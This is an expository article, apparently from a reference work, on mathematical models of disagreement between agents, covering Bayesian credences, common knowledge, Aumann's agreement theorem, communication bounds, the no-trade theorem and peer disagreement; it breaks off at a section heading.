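# Mathematical models of disagreement between agents

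## What a mathematical model of disagreement has to represent

Mathematical models of disagreement describe two or more agents whose judgments differ. An agent may be a person, a committee or a computer program. A model represents what each agent believes, has learned and wants, and can be used to work out why the agents differ and whether anything should lead them to agree. Economists, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have built such models, most of them based on probability theory.

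Suppose Ruth puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and Omar puts it at 40%. They may not disagree, because Ruth may mean rain anywhere in the county and Omar may mean rain on his own street. Forecasters in the United States faced this problem when they began publishing chances of rain nationwide in 1966, and they solved it by defining exactly what the figure refers to. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* gives it as the chance of at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a specific point over a specific period. The chance of rain somewhere in a county is usually higher than the chance at any one point in it. So a model first needs a claim exact enough that both people are judging the same thing. Here, the claim is that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at the town's railway station tomorrow.

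If Ruth and Omar still say 60% and 40%, there are several possible reasons. Weather apps give a fair idea of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that app providers lack observations for many places and that the observations they do have may be hours old. Different apps also process them differently. The forecasting models behind the apps all contain the same laws of physics, but as The Daily Telegraph (2019) explained, they can start from different observations, include different amounts of detail and solve the equations in different ways. Nobody could tell from the two percentages alone which of these caused the disagreement, so a model has to contain more than the percentages.

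### Credences and how they change

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. Ruth's credence in rain is 0.60. On one interpretation, based on betting, this means she should be willing to pay up to 60 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it rains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard rules for an agent's credences. The agent lists possibilities of which exactly one must be true and gives each a credence of zero or more, so that the total is 1. The credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim holds. The best-known argument for these rules uses betting tickets that pay 100 dollars if a claim is true. A person with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain would pay 75 dollars for a ticket on rain and 30 for a ticket on no rain. Exactly one ticket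 would pay out, so the person would lose 5 dollars whatever the weather. Critics object that a person who hates gambling may refuse a ticket at any price without being any less confident of rain, and that a threat of losing money seems the wrong kind of reason for believing one thing rather than another. Some philosophers therefore argue instead that whenever credences break the rules, some other set would be more accurate however things turn out.

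Now give Ruth a barometer, an instrument that measures air pressure, which tends to fall before rain. Before she looks at it, she has these credences:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

These are her prior, the credences she holds before she takes in the evidence. Her prior credence in rain is 0.40. She then sees that the barometer has fallen, so she crosses out the row that this excludes and divides the remaining entries, 0.30 and 0.20, by their total of 0.50 to make them sum to 1. The results are 0.60 and 0.40, so her posterior credence in rain, the one she holds after the evidence, is 0.60. The ratio of the two entries stays at three to two. This is reasonable because both possibilities include a falling barometer, so seeing that it has fallen does not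 by itself favor either one.

Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, expresses the same step as a formula. Write $R$ for rain, $F$ for a falling barometer, and $P(R \mid F)$ for the credence in rain given the fall:

$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(F)} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.40}{0.50} = 0.60$$

In the table, Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.40 and rain with a falling barometer a probability of 0.30, so her probability that the barometer falls if rain is coming is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Her probability that it falls if no rain is coming is 0.20/0.60, or one-third.

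Omar may see the same barometer as Ruth, trust it equally, apply the same rule, and still reach a different posterior without either of them making a mistake in the calculation. Suppose he started with a credence of only 0.20 in rain. Then "falls and rain" has a probability of 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15, "falls and no rain" has a probability of a third of 0.80, or about 0.27, and his posterior is 0.15 divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.36.

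Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one of the agents has made a mistake in the prior, and Bayes' rule does not settle the question. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Under Bayes' rule, some consistent priors make that person more confident that the next raven will be black, and other equally consistent priors do not. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any prior whose credences are consistent with each other. Objective Bayesians also want the prior to be free from bias, which for many of them means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The result then depends on how the possibilities are divided. An even spread over "rain" and "no rain" gives rain a probability of one half, while an even spread over "no rain", "drizzle" and "downpour" gives it two thirds.

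*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) reports the economist John Harsanyi's stronger position that differences in credence should come only from differences in information. On this view, people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Many models build this in as a common prior, the assumption that the agents had the same credences before they received different evidence. If Harsanyi is right, and Ruth and Omar still differ after pooling everything they have ever learned, at least one of them has made a mistake. On the subjective view, both may be perfectly rational, and further discussion need not bring them to agree.

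### What each agent can tell apart

All the evidence did in the barometer example was rule out some possibilities. This suggests that we can represent an agent's evidence by dividing all the possibilities into sets, where the agent can tell which set contains the truth but cannot tell the members of a set apart. This division is the agent's information partition, and each set is a cell. Ruth, who has a barometer, has two cells, one for each row of the table. If Omar has no barometer, he has a single cell containing all four possibilities.

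To find an agent's posterior under Aumann's definition, we take the cell that contains the truth and divide the prior probability of the part where the claim holds by the prior probability of the whole cell. Ruth's posterior is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60, and Omar's is 0.40/1, or 0.40. Here they have the same prior, and the original disagreement of 60% against 40% comes entirely from the barometer.

The partition also gives a definition of knowledge, in which an agent knows a claim if it holds throughout the cell that contains the truth. Ruth knows that the barometer has fallen, but she does not know that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) points out that an agent with a partition always knows what she does not know, so the standard models cannot represent someone to whom a possibility has never occurred. They can represent Omar as uncertain whether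 the barometer fell, but not as someone who has never heard of barometers.

Agents also have beliefs about each other's information, so the models need to distinguish what everyone knows from what is common knowledge, which ordinary language often blurs. A claim is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. If each student has heard this privately and thinks that nobody else has, then everyone knows it, but it is not common knowledge. It becomes common knowledge when one student says it aloud in front of the rest.

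Partitions show what the announcement changes. Take two students, Lena and Raj, and four possibilities. In three of them the instructor will be late, and either both students have heard, only Lena has, or only Raj has. In the fourth he will be on time and there was nothing to hear. Suppose that both have in fact heard. Lena cannot tell whether Raj has heard, but the instructor is late either way, so she knows that he will be late. Raj knows it by the same reasoning. But if only Lena had heard, Raj could not have ruled out that the instructor would be on time, so Lena does not know that Raj knows. A truthful announcement in class removes the on-time possibility for both students. Each then knows that the instructor will be late, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

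Aumann made this into a general test. A claim is common knowledge if it holds at every possibility one can reach from the truth by repeatedly moving to a possibility that one agent cannot tell apart from the current one, switching agents each time. If there are finitely many possibilities, this test replaces the endless list of "she knows that he knows" with a check that one can finish.

Sources disagree about whether real people ever have common knowledge. Pinker, in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, holds that nobody has to think through the infinite chain, because a conspicuous public event can create common knowledge at once. *Contra common knowledge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, maintains that it never occurs in the real world. The classroom example shows the difficulty, since Raj may have had his earphones in, or Lena may wonder whether he had. The essay seems right about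 the strict definition. The concept can still be useful, because theorists have also worked out approximate versions, but it matters how much a model that assumes common knowledge depends on the strict one.

### What each agent wants

To predict what an agent will do, a model needs a utility function as well as credences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. In the usual account, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the action will lead to that outcome.

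Suppose Ruth and Omar have planned a picnic. Ruth assigns a utility of 10 to a dry picnic, −10 to a wet one and 0 to staying at home. Her credence in rain is 0.60, so the picnic has an expected utility of 0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 10 = −2 for her, and she stays at home. Omar has the same credence and the same utilities, except that he minds rain less and assigns −5 to a wet picnic. The picnic's expected utility for him is 4 − 3 = 1, so he wants to go. He would also want to go if he shared all of Ruth's utilities but had a credence in rain of 0.36, as in the earlier example, because the expected utility would then be 2.8. Someone who knew only that Omar wanted to go could not tell whether he differed from Ruth in his beliefs or in his utilities.

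The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates disagreements over what to believe from disagreements over what to do. A person can suspend judgment on a claim, but action has no equivalent, because a doctor who is still deciding whether to operate is meanwhile not operating. The entry also notes that one can turn any dispute about action into a dispute about belief by restating it as a claim, such as "we should go on the picnic". This lets philosophers discuss all disagreements together, but a model that does the same loses the distinction between belief and action that the two sums above preserve.

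### Measuring a disagreement

Researchers mostly use one of two definitions of disagreement, and Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, find both in psychology, political science, computer science, philosophy and linguistics. Under binary divergence, two people disagree when one accepts a claim that the other rejects. If a model has only credences to go on, it can count people as disagreeing when they fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Continuous divergence is the absolute difference between two credences in the same claim, as in Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*:

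$$\text{divergence} = |P_A(H) - P_B(H)|$$

where $P_A(H)$ and $P_B(H)$ are the credences of agents A and B in the claim $H$. For Ruth at 0.60 and Omar at 0.40 it is 0.20.

The two definitions can rank the same cases in opposite orders. In binary terms, Ruth and Omar disagree because they are on opposite sides of 0.5, but Ruth and a neighbour who is 95% sure of rain do not, although the divergence between them is 0.35. Continuous divergence captures more differences, but it also treats some differences as equal that may not feel equal. Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo imagine four people with credences of 0.28, 0.52, 0.76 and 1 in the claim that climate change is happening. Each is 0.24 from the next, but many people would call the step from 0.28 to 0.52, which crosses the midpoint, a bigger disagreement than the step from 0.76 to 1.

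Both definitions also assume that there is a fact to be right or wrong about. When two friends disagree about whether a dish is tasty, there may be no such fact.

### Four places where two agents can differ

The model so far has four sources of difference between agents: evidence, prior, utility and representation. An agent's representation consists of the concepts, hypotheses and links between them that it uses to describe the subject. In every case in the table below, Ruth has a prior of 0.40, sees the barometer fall, updates to 0.60 and stays at home. Omar differs from her in one respect at a time.

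| Omar differs in | How | His credence in rain | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | He has no barometer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Prior | He starts at 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Representation | He thinks this barometer's readings have no connection with rain | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Utility | He minds a wet picnic less | 0.60 | 0 |

The rows for evidence and representation have the same divergence, but the two disagreements need different remedies. Ruth can settle the disagreement about evidence by telling Omar what the barometer did. In the disagreement about representation, he already knows what it did, and knowing hasn't changed his belief. The distinction between representation and prior is partly a modelling choice, since a modeller could include Omar's doubts about the barometer in his prior over the four possibilities. The distinction is clearer when one person has no concept of something the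 other takes for granted.

A model that lets all four vary at once can fit almost any disagreement, so it explains very little. Each case below therefore fixes some and lets others vary. For example, two forecasters start with the same prior but receive different evidence, while Galileo and Pope Urban VIII interpret the same observations differently.

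## Two forecasters with the same starting assumptions and different evidence

Suppose again that two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, share a prior but only Ruth has a barometer. Her probability is 0.60 and his is 0.40. Ruth then tells Omar her probability, but not what the barometer showed. Omar knows that she would be at 0.60 if the barometer had fallen and at 0.20 if it had not, so he infers that it fell and moves to 0.60.

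Aumann proved that agreement does not require evidence this simple. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. They do not have to share their evidence, or even know what sort of evidence the other has. If they did share all of it, the result would be obvious, since the same prior and the same evidence give the same posterior. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Econlib quotes, explain why knowing each other's posteriors is enough by calling someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

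### The theorem and its proof

The proof uses Aumann's test for common knowledge. Let $M$ be the set of possibilities that the test reaches from the truth. If $M$ contains one member of one of Ruth's cells, it contains the whole cell, because she cannot tell the members apart. So $M$ is made up of whole cells of Ruth's, and by the same reasoning it is also made up of whole cells of Omar's.

Let $A$ be the event, $q_R$ Ruth's posterior and $q_O$ Omar's. Since it is common knowledge that Ruth's posterior is $q_R$, it must be $q_R$ in every one of her cells inside $M$. For each such cell $C$, the definition of a posterior gives

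$$P(A \cap C) = q_R \, P(C)$$

where $A \cap C$ is the part of the cell in which the event happens. Adding these equations over all of Ruth's cells in $M$ gives $P(A \cap M) = q_R \, P(M)$. Adding over Omar's cells gives $P(A \cap M) = q_O \, P(M)$. The left-hand sides are the same and $P(M)$ is above zero, so $q_R = q_O$.

If Ruth's credence in the event is 0.60 in every piece of $M$, the event has a probability of 0.60 in $M$ as a whole. Omar divides $M$ into different pieces, but this doesn't change the event's probability in $M$. Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once one has the right framework.

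The theorem can fail if the two only know each other's posteriors. Aumann's example has four equally likely possibilities, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Ruth can tell only whether the truth is in $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$, and Omar can tell only whether it is in $\{a,b,c\}$ or is $d$. The event happens at $a$ and $d$, and the truth is $a$. Ruth's posterior is 1/2 and Omar's is 1/3. Ruth knows Omar's posterior, because it is 1/3 at both $a$ and $b$. Omar knows hers, because it is 1/2 everywhere. But Omar cannot rule out $c$, and if the truth were $c$, Ruth could not rule out $d$, where Omar would be certain of the event. So Omar does not know that Ruth knows his posterior, which is why their posteriors can still differ, here by 1/6.

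Aumann also assumes that each person knows the other's partition, as Omar knew that Ruth had a barometer. He argues that this assumption doesn't make the model less general, because a full description of a possibility already includes what each person learns in it. But to use such descriptions, Ruth would have to represent every state that her own brain and Omar's might be in, and it is not obvious that a brain can hold a list of all its own possible states.

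### How an exchange of numbers reaches agreement

When two people who trust each other share their posteriors, those posteriors become common knowledge. But hearing the other person's posterior may change the listener's own, which the listener must then announce. After each announcement, the listener rules out every possibility in which the speaker would have given a different number. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that this exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite.

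Ruth and Omar start with nine equally likely weather patterns, numbered 1 to 9, with rain only in patterns 3 and 4. Ruth learns from her instruments which of the sets $\{1,2,3\}$, $\{4,5,6\}$ and $\{7,8,9\}$ contains the true pattern. Omar learns from his which of $\{1,2,3,4\}$, $\{5,6,7,8\}$ and $\{9\}$ contains it. The true pattern is 1, so it will stay dry. Ruth speaks first.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Patterns still open to an outsider |
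|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Omar: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ruth: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Omar: 1/3 | Nothing more | 1 to 3 |

Ruth's first announcement does not change Omar's forecast, because his instruments had already excluded patterns 7, 8 and 9. His reply does not change hers, because she had already excluded 5 and 6. She therefore announces 1/3 again, and Omar learns more from this than from her first announcement. If the true pattern had been 4, she would have started with $\{4,5,6\}$, excluded 5 and 6 after hearing Omar's 1/2, and become certain of rain. Since she is not certain, Omar can exclude pattern 4, which lowers his forecast from 1/2 to 1/3.

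Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of steps, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step, when they agree.

Different amounts of evidence can also produce the same posterior. Aumann imagines a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. One person tosses it once and gets heads, the other tosses it once and gets tails, and their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. If they share these figures and each knows the other tossed once, both move to 1/2. But three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3, and one head in four also gives 1/3. Someone who doesn't know how many tosses the other person saw may reasonably give more weight to their own, so one exchange of figures need not produce agreement. The theorem implies only that if they keep announcing revised figures, the figures will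 eventually match.

A transcript of an argument can hardly ever count for or against this theory unless one knows what the speakers believed beforehand and what they have seen. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite sequence of alternating opinions could have come from two rational agents with a common prior, provided that when one announces a credence of 0 or 1, the other agrees at once. For example, two agents could each say 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The proof constructs such a case by working backward from the final opinion. Each stage adds possibilities, weighted so that the speaker would give the required number whatever she had seen, and her announcement therefore reveals nothing at that point. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis find the result comforting, since a heated argument might turn out to be the early part of a rational one.

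### When agreement wastes information

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to Ruth and the other to Omar, and asks each to announce their credence that the coins match. Ruth sees heads. Omar's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she announces 1/2. She would have announced the same if she had seen tails, so Omar learns nothing about her coin. Omar also announces 1/2, and Ruth learns nothing about his. They agree from the start and their posteriors are common knowledge, so repeating the announcements would reveal nothing more. Yet together they have enough information to settle the question, and if either said which face they saw, the other would know whether the coins match.

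Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted in 1982 that agents who announce their posteriors may reach a different credence from the one they would reach by exchanging the evidence itself, and this example is the extreme case. They also proved that such cases are rare, since for a randomly chosen prior the two credences coincide with probability 1. A small change to the coins shows why. If each coin has a 51% chance of heads, Ruth says 0.51 when she sees heads and 0.49 when she sees tails, so Omar can tell which she saw and knows at once whether the two coins match.

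That result depends on Ruth and Omar announcing exact figures. If they round to the nearest 10%, they go back to saying 50% forever. This limits the result in practice, because people usually round the credences they announce.

Later work identifies conditions under which agreement does bring accuracy. One, called "rectangle substitutes", comes from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Roughly, it requires that each agent's evidence be worth less to someone who already has the other's, as with two thermometers in the same garden. Agents who meet the condition and nearly agree are also close to the credence they would have if they pooled all their evidence. The coins violate it completely, since each is worthless alone and decisive with the other. Agents can also waste much of their evidence when they announce which action they think best without giving a credence. *Computationally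 Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that the value secured by this sort of agreement falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

### How long agreement takes

A proof that a conversation must end is not much use if it would take centuries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), suspected that this might be why honest, rational people still disagree, and found that it is not. He relaxed the goal to approximate agreement, in which the two credences are within $\varepsilon$ of each other with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If Ruth and Omar take turns announcing their exact credences, they reach this after at most

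$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

messages. To come within 0.1 of each other with 95% probability, they need at most $1/(0.05 \times 0.01) = 2{,}000$. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows.

The proof tracks the square of each forecaster's credence, averaged over all the possibilities. This average tends to be higher for a better-informed forecaster, whose credences lie closer to 0 or 1. When Ruth announces her credence, Omar learns it and updates his own. Aaronson shows that the average of his squared credence then exceeds the average of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two credences. As long as they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $\delta$, each message therefore raises the average by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Because the average cannot exceed 1, the probability of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ must fall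 below $\delta$ within $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

An exact credence may have infinitely many decimal places, so Aaronson also considered agents who say only whether their credence is "high", "low" or "medium" relative to what a listener with no private evidence would think. The number of messages is still of order $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$, but his proof multiplies it by 3,072, so 2,000 messages become about six million. He did not try to reduce that constant. He also found cases in which agents need nearly $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages if they announce their credences, but only two if they follow a different procedure and deliberately blur what they send. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this kind from a single quantity to several at once.

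The 95% is a probability under the agents' shared prior, so before they start, both can expect to end up close. The bound limits the number of messages but not the computation needed to decide what to send. Aaronson has a method by which agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal ones, but its running time grows exponentially in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, which is eight billion for the figures above. He accepts that this is impractical.

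Real conversation is far from the model, as another result in the same paper shows. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice is about to tell him that she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior and both follow Bayes' rule, she should expect him to move to 90% on average, not to the 10% or 15% that most people would guess, because his new credence will take account of everything he can infer from her figure. He may end up above or below 90%, but she cannot predict which. People who can reliably predict that a friend will remain unconvinced therefore do not meet the theorem's conditions.

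### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions private information gives people no good reason to bet against each other. Under those conditions, a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the season has no good reason to buy or sell, though the report seems to provide one.

Milgrom and Stokey's "Information, Trade and Common Knowledge" assumes that no trader likes risk for its own sake and that the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit some without harming others. Each trader then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it, then nobody strictly gains from it, and if all the traders dislike risk, no trade takes place. The proof resembles Aumann's. Let $M$ be the set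 of states that the traders commonly know to contain the truth, and suppose the trade made somebody better off and nobody worse off throughout $M$. Then, before anyone had private information, the traders could have agreed to trade whenever the truth lay in $M$. That agreement would have benefited some without harming others, which contradicts the assumption that no such exchange was left.

The intuition is that anyone who accepts your bet has given you a reason to doubt it. An example from the paper, retold here as a bet on rain, shows how much reasoning this can take. There are five possible signals, with these prior probabilities:

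| Signal | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ruth learns whether the signal is in $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,4\}$ or $\{5\}$. Omar learns whether it is in $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ or $\{4,5\}$. Under the bet, Omar pays Ruth a dollar if it rains and she pays him a dollar if it does not. The signal is 3. Ruth's credence in rain is 0.20/0.30, or 2/3, so she wants to bet. Omar's credence that it will stay dry is also 2/3, so he does too. Both still want to bet after considering the other's willingness. Ruth can work out that Omar would accept after signal 3 or signal 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance, and he can reason the same way about hers.

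Now suppose it is common knowledge that both reason as well as they can. After signal 1, Omar knows that rain is likely and refuses. So if Ruth has learned $\{1,2\}$ and Omar accepts, the signal must be 2, which is bad for her, so she should refuse. She should also refuse after signal 5. Omar can work this out, so if he has learned $\{4,5\}$ and Ruth accepts, the signal must be 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too. The bet can go ahead only when the signal is 3, and then the chance of rain is exactly one half. Neither expects to gain, so anyone even slightly averse to risk will decline.

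The theorem does not require a common prior. The traders may start with different credences in rain, provided they agree on how likely each signal is if it rains and how likely it is if it does not. Milgrom and Stokey call such beliefs concordant. The traders' different opinions about rain give them no new reason to trade, because they have already placed whatever bets those opinions justified. (Agents with different priors can both expect to gain from a bet, as the case of the two duellists will show.) Prices can still move to reflect the traders' combined private information, even though no one trades.

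People do trade on news, so at least one of the conditions must fail in real markets. Some traders need cash or insurance, others disagree about what the news means, and some may reason badly. Geanakoplos (1989) studied errors in handling information and found that agents need to reason better to avoid speculation in equilibrium than to avoid agreeing to disagree, though in both cases they can fall somewhat short of the ideal that partitions represent. Two people could therefore make mistakes that leave Aumann's conclusion intact and still bet against each other.

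### Whether rational agents should share a prior

Everything so far except concordance assumes a common prior, which Harsanyi thought rational people should have. Aumann observed that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He did not think the evidence conclusive, since Ruth may respect Omar's intelligence and still suspect him of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome information. He added that methods for reconciling experts' probabilities make most sense on Harsanyi's view. Comparing probabilities is a way for experts to exchange information if they differ because of what they know, but it is unclear what the comparison achieves if they differ because they were born with different priors.

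The economist Stephen Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), argued that the ordinary idea of a rational agent does not require two agents to have the same prior. Economists often kept the assumption because they feared that a model without it could explain anything, and Morris replied that models with different priors can still make definite predictions. Faruk Gul, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), questioned whether the assumption is meaningful. In these models a possibility includes what Ruth and Omar believe about each other. There was never a time when they surveyed all such possibilities without any information, so it is odd to require them to have agreed then. The modeler constructs the prior from their present beliefs.

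In a reply to Gul published the same year, Aumann argued that the assumption does not need such a time, because it can be stated as a condition on people's present beliefs. Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet each worked out such a condition. In a finite model, the agents' present beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that they all expect to gain. This answers the charge that the assumption is meaningless, but it does not show that rational people must satisfy it, and it does not seem to me to address Morris's objection.

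Robin Hanson took a different approach in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) and asked what agents believe about where their priors came from. Suppose Ruth learns that a coin toss at her birth gave her a prior of 0.40 for rain and gave Omar 0.20, and that the reverse was equally likely. She also accepts that the coin had nothing to do with the weather. Hanson requires her prior to match what she would believe about rain if she began by considering all the priors that she and Omar might have received, and then learned which ones they got. The result of an irrelevant coin toss should not change her view of the weather, so it cannot justify her having 0.40 rather than 0.20. To keep a different prior from Omar's, she has to believe that the process that produced hers was connected with the facts in a way that the process that produced his was not. Omar has to believe the reverse,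 so they disagree about the origins of their priors.

Aaronson reaches a similar conclusion by tracing the disagreement back in time. If Ruth and Omar differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and the teachers were just more evidence. Going back as far as possible leaves only genes to explain the disagreement, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would have reversed if they had inherited different genes.

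These arguments challenge someone who admits that their prior is an accident but keeps it anyway. They are weaker against someone who rejects Hanson's condition. A subjective Bayesian can say that the view Ruth takes when she stands back is just another prior, and that Omar doesn't have to stand back and reach the same view.

### Agreement under weaker assumptions

Work published in 2026 weakens both of the theorem's main assumptions. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) deals with common knowledge that is only approximate. This is relevant to the objection in *Contra common knowledge* that strict common knowledge never occurs.

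Their definition uses two numbers, which have different meanings from Aaronson's $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. Choose some set of possibilities $B$. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the share of $B$'s probability in which the two posteriors are not what the agents take them to be. The number $\delta$ limits how far $B$ is from being something that each agent can recognize: for each of them, there must be a set that the agent can recognize and that differs from $B$ by at most a share $\delta$ of $B$'s probability. If both numbers are zero, this is ordinary common knowledge. Provided that $3\delta + 2\varepsilon$ is at most 1, the posteriors $q_R$ and $q_O$ satisfy

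$$|q_R - q_O| \le \frac{2\delta + \varepsilon}{1 + \delta}$$

If $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.01, the posteriors can differ by at most about 0.03. If both are 0.05, the limit is about 0.14, and if both are 0.2, the largest equal values that the condition allows, it is 0.5. In Aumann's four-possibility example, Ruth's posterior is 1/2 and Omar's is 1/3 everywhere except at $d$, which has probability one quarter. If $B$ is all four possibilities, then $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so the formula allows a difference of at most 0.25. The actual difference is about 0.17.

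Earlier researchers had proved similar limits for models whose possibilities one can list. The new theorem also covers quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, and the paper applies related results to agents who mishear each other. Suppose Ruth and Omar keep exchanging credences in an event with a prior probability of one half, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 distorts each message. The result guarantees that their typical long-run gap, measured as a root mean square, is at most 0.1. Disagreement therefore remains bounded when common knowledge is imperfect, but small imperfections can allow much larger disagreements.

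Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026), in *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, drop the assumption that there is a true state of the world which the agents are trying to discover. This matters in quantum theory, where physicists dispute whether measurements reveal a state that was already there. Cepollaro and Di Biagio show that the agents need only share a prior over the results that each of them might observe.

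In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) give each agent a collection of conditional credences of the form "if I learned this, I would believe that", and do not require these to come from a shared prior. They also replace common knowledge with common certainty, where being certain of something means giving it a credence of 1. They prove that the agents' posteriors must be equal if three conditions hold: each agent is certain of her own credences; anything she is certain of, given what she has learned, counts as part of her information; and both agents have the same credences given the smallest set that contains the truth and that both could learn.

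This example shows why the condition about certainty is needed. Ruth and Omar both start out certain that the truth is $d$, but it is $b$. Ruth learns that it is $b$ or $c$, and Omar learns that it is $a$, $b$ or $c$. Both had given these possibilities a credence of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero and doesn't determine their new credences. Ruth becomes certain of $b$ and Omar becomes certain of $c$, so her credence in $b$ is now 1 and his is 0. Both are certain of these credences, certain that the other is certain, and so on, even though they began with the same prior. If their certainties count as information, this common certainty of disagreement disappears.

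In another of the paper's examples, the agents agree without a common prior. Ruth starts out certain that the truth is $a$ or $b$, and Omar starts out certain that it is $c$ or $d$. But both would give $a$ and $b$ equal credence if they learned that the truth was one of those two. So when the truth is $a$ or $b$, they both end up with a credence of 1/2 in $a$. Their different starting points make no difference here because they agree on how to divide their credence in the situation they are actually in.

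Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether the theorem holds without the condition that agents are certain of their own credences. The condition that the agents match on what both could learn is much weaker than a common prior, since it applies only around the truth. But it is still a local version of Harsanyi's principle that agents with the same information should have the same credences, so it excludes people who interpret the same observations differently, as Galileo and Pope Urban VIII did.

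## Two diners who work out different shares of the same bill

Five friends at a restaurant can all see the total on the bill, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost equally. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes confident that each person owes 43 dollars, and the other becomes just as confident that each owes 45. Over the years the two have been right equally often, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. The philosopher David Christensen published this case in 2007 and asked how confident each should be after hearing the other's answer.

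Ruth and Omar could settle their disagreement about rain because Ruth had seen a barometer and Omar had not. The diners have seen the same bill, so neither has a fact the other lacks. Aumann's theorem does not help, because it assumes agents who never miscalculate. The bill and the rules of arithmetic determine the share, so an ideal Bayesian would be certain of the right answer from the start. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, notes that this makes Bayesian methods awkward to apply to people who reason imperfectly.

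One way round the problem is to treat each diner's answer as a reading from an instrument that sometimes fails. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* retells a calculation of this kind by Brandon Carey, which can be applied to the diners. Suppose that on 80% of evenings both get the right answer, on 10% both get the same wrong answer, on 5% only the first diner is right, and on 5% only the second is. Before they compare answers, the first diner should be 85% confident in her own. If she learns that they disagree, her confidence should fall to 50%, because she is right on half of the evenings when their answers differ. It should fall further if both can be wrong in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two students who know from experience that when they disagree about a mathematics problem, each is right 40% of the time and neither is right the other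 20%. When they disagree, each should be 40% confident in their own answer.

Philosophers call the diners epistemic peers. Some require peers to match in evidence, intelligence and freedom from bias. On Adam Elga's definition, you count someone as a peer about a claim if you think that, supposing you disagree about it, the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken. You might think that Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether the climate is warming, but expect her to agree with you, and so be 95% sure that she is wrong if she denies it. She is then not your peer in Elga's sense.

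### The case for moving

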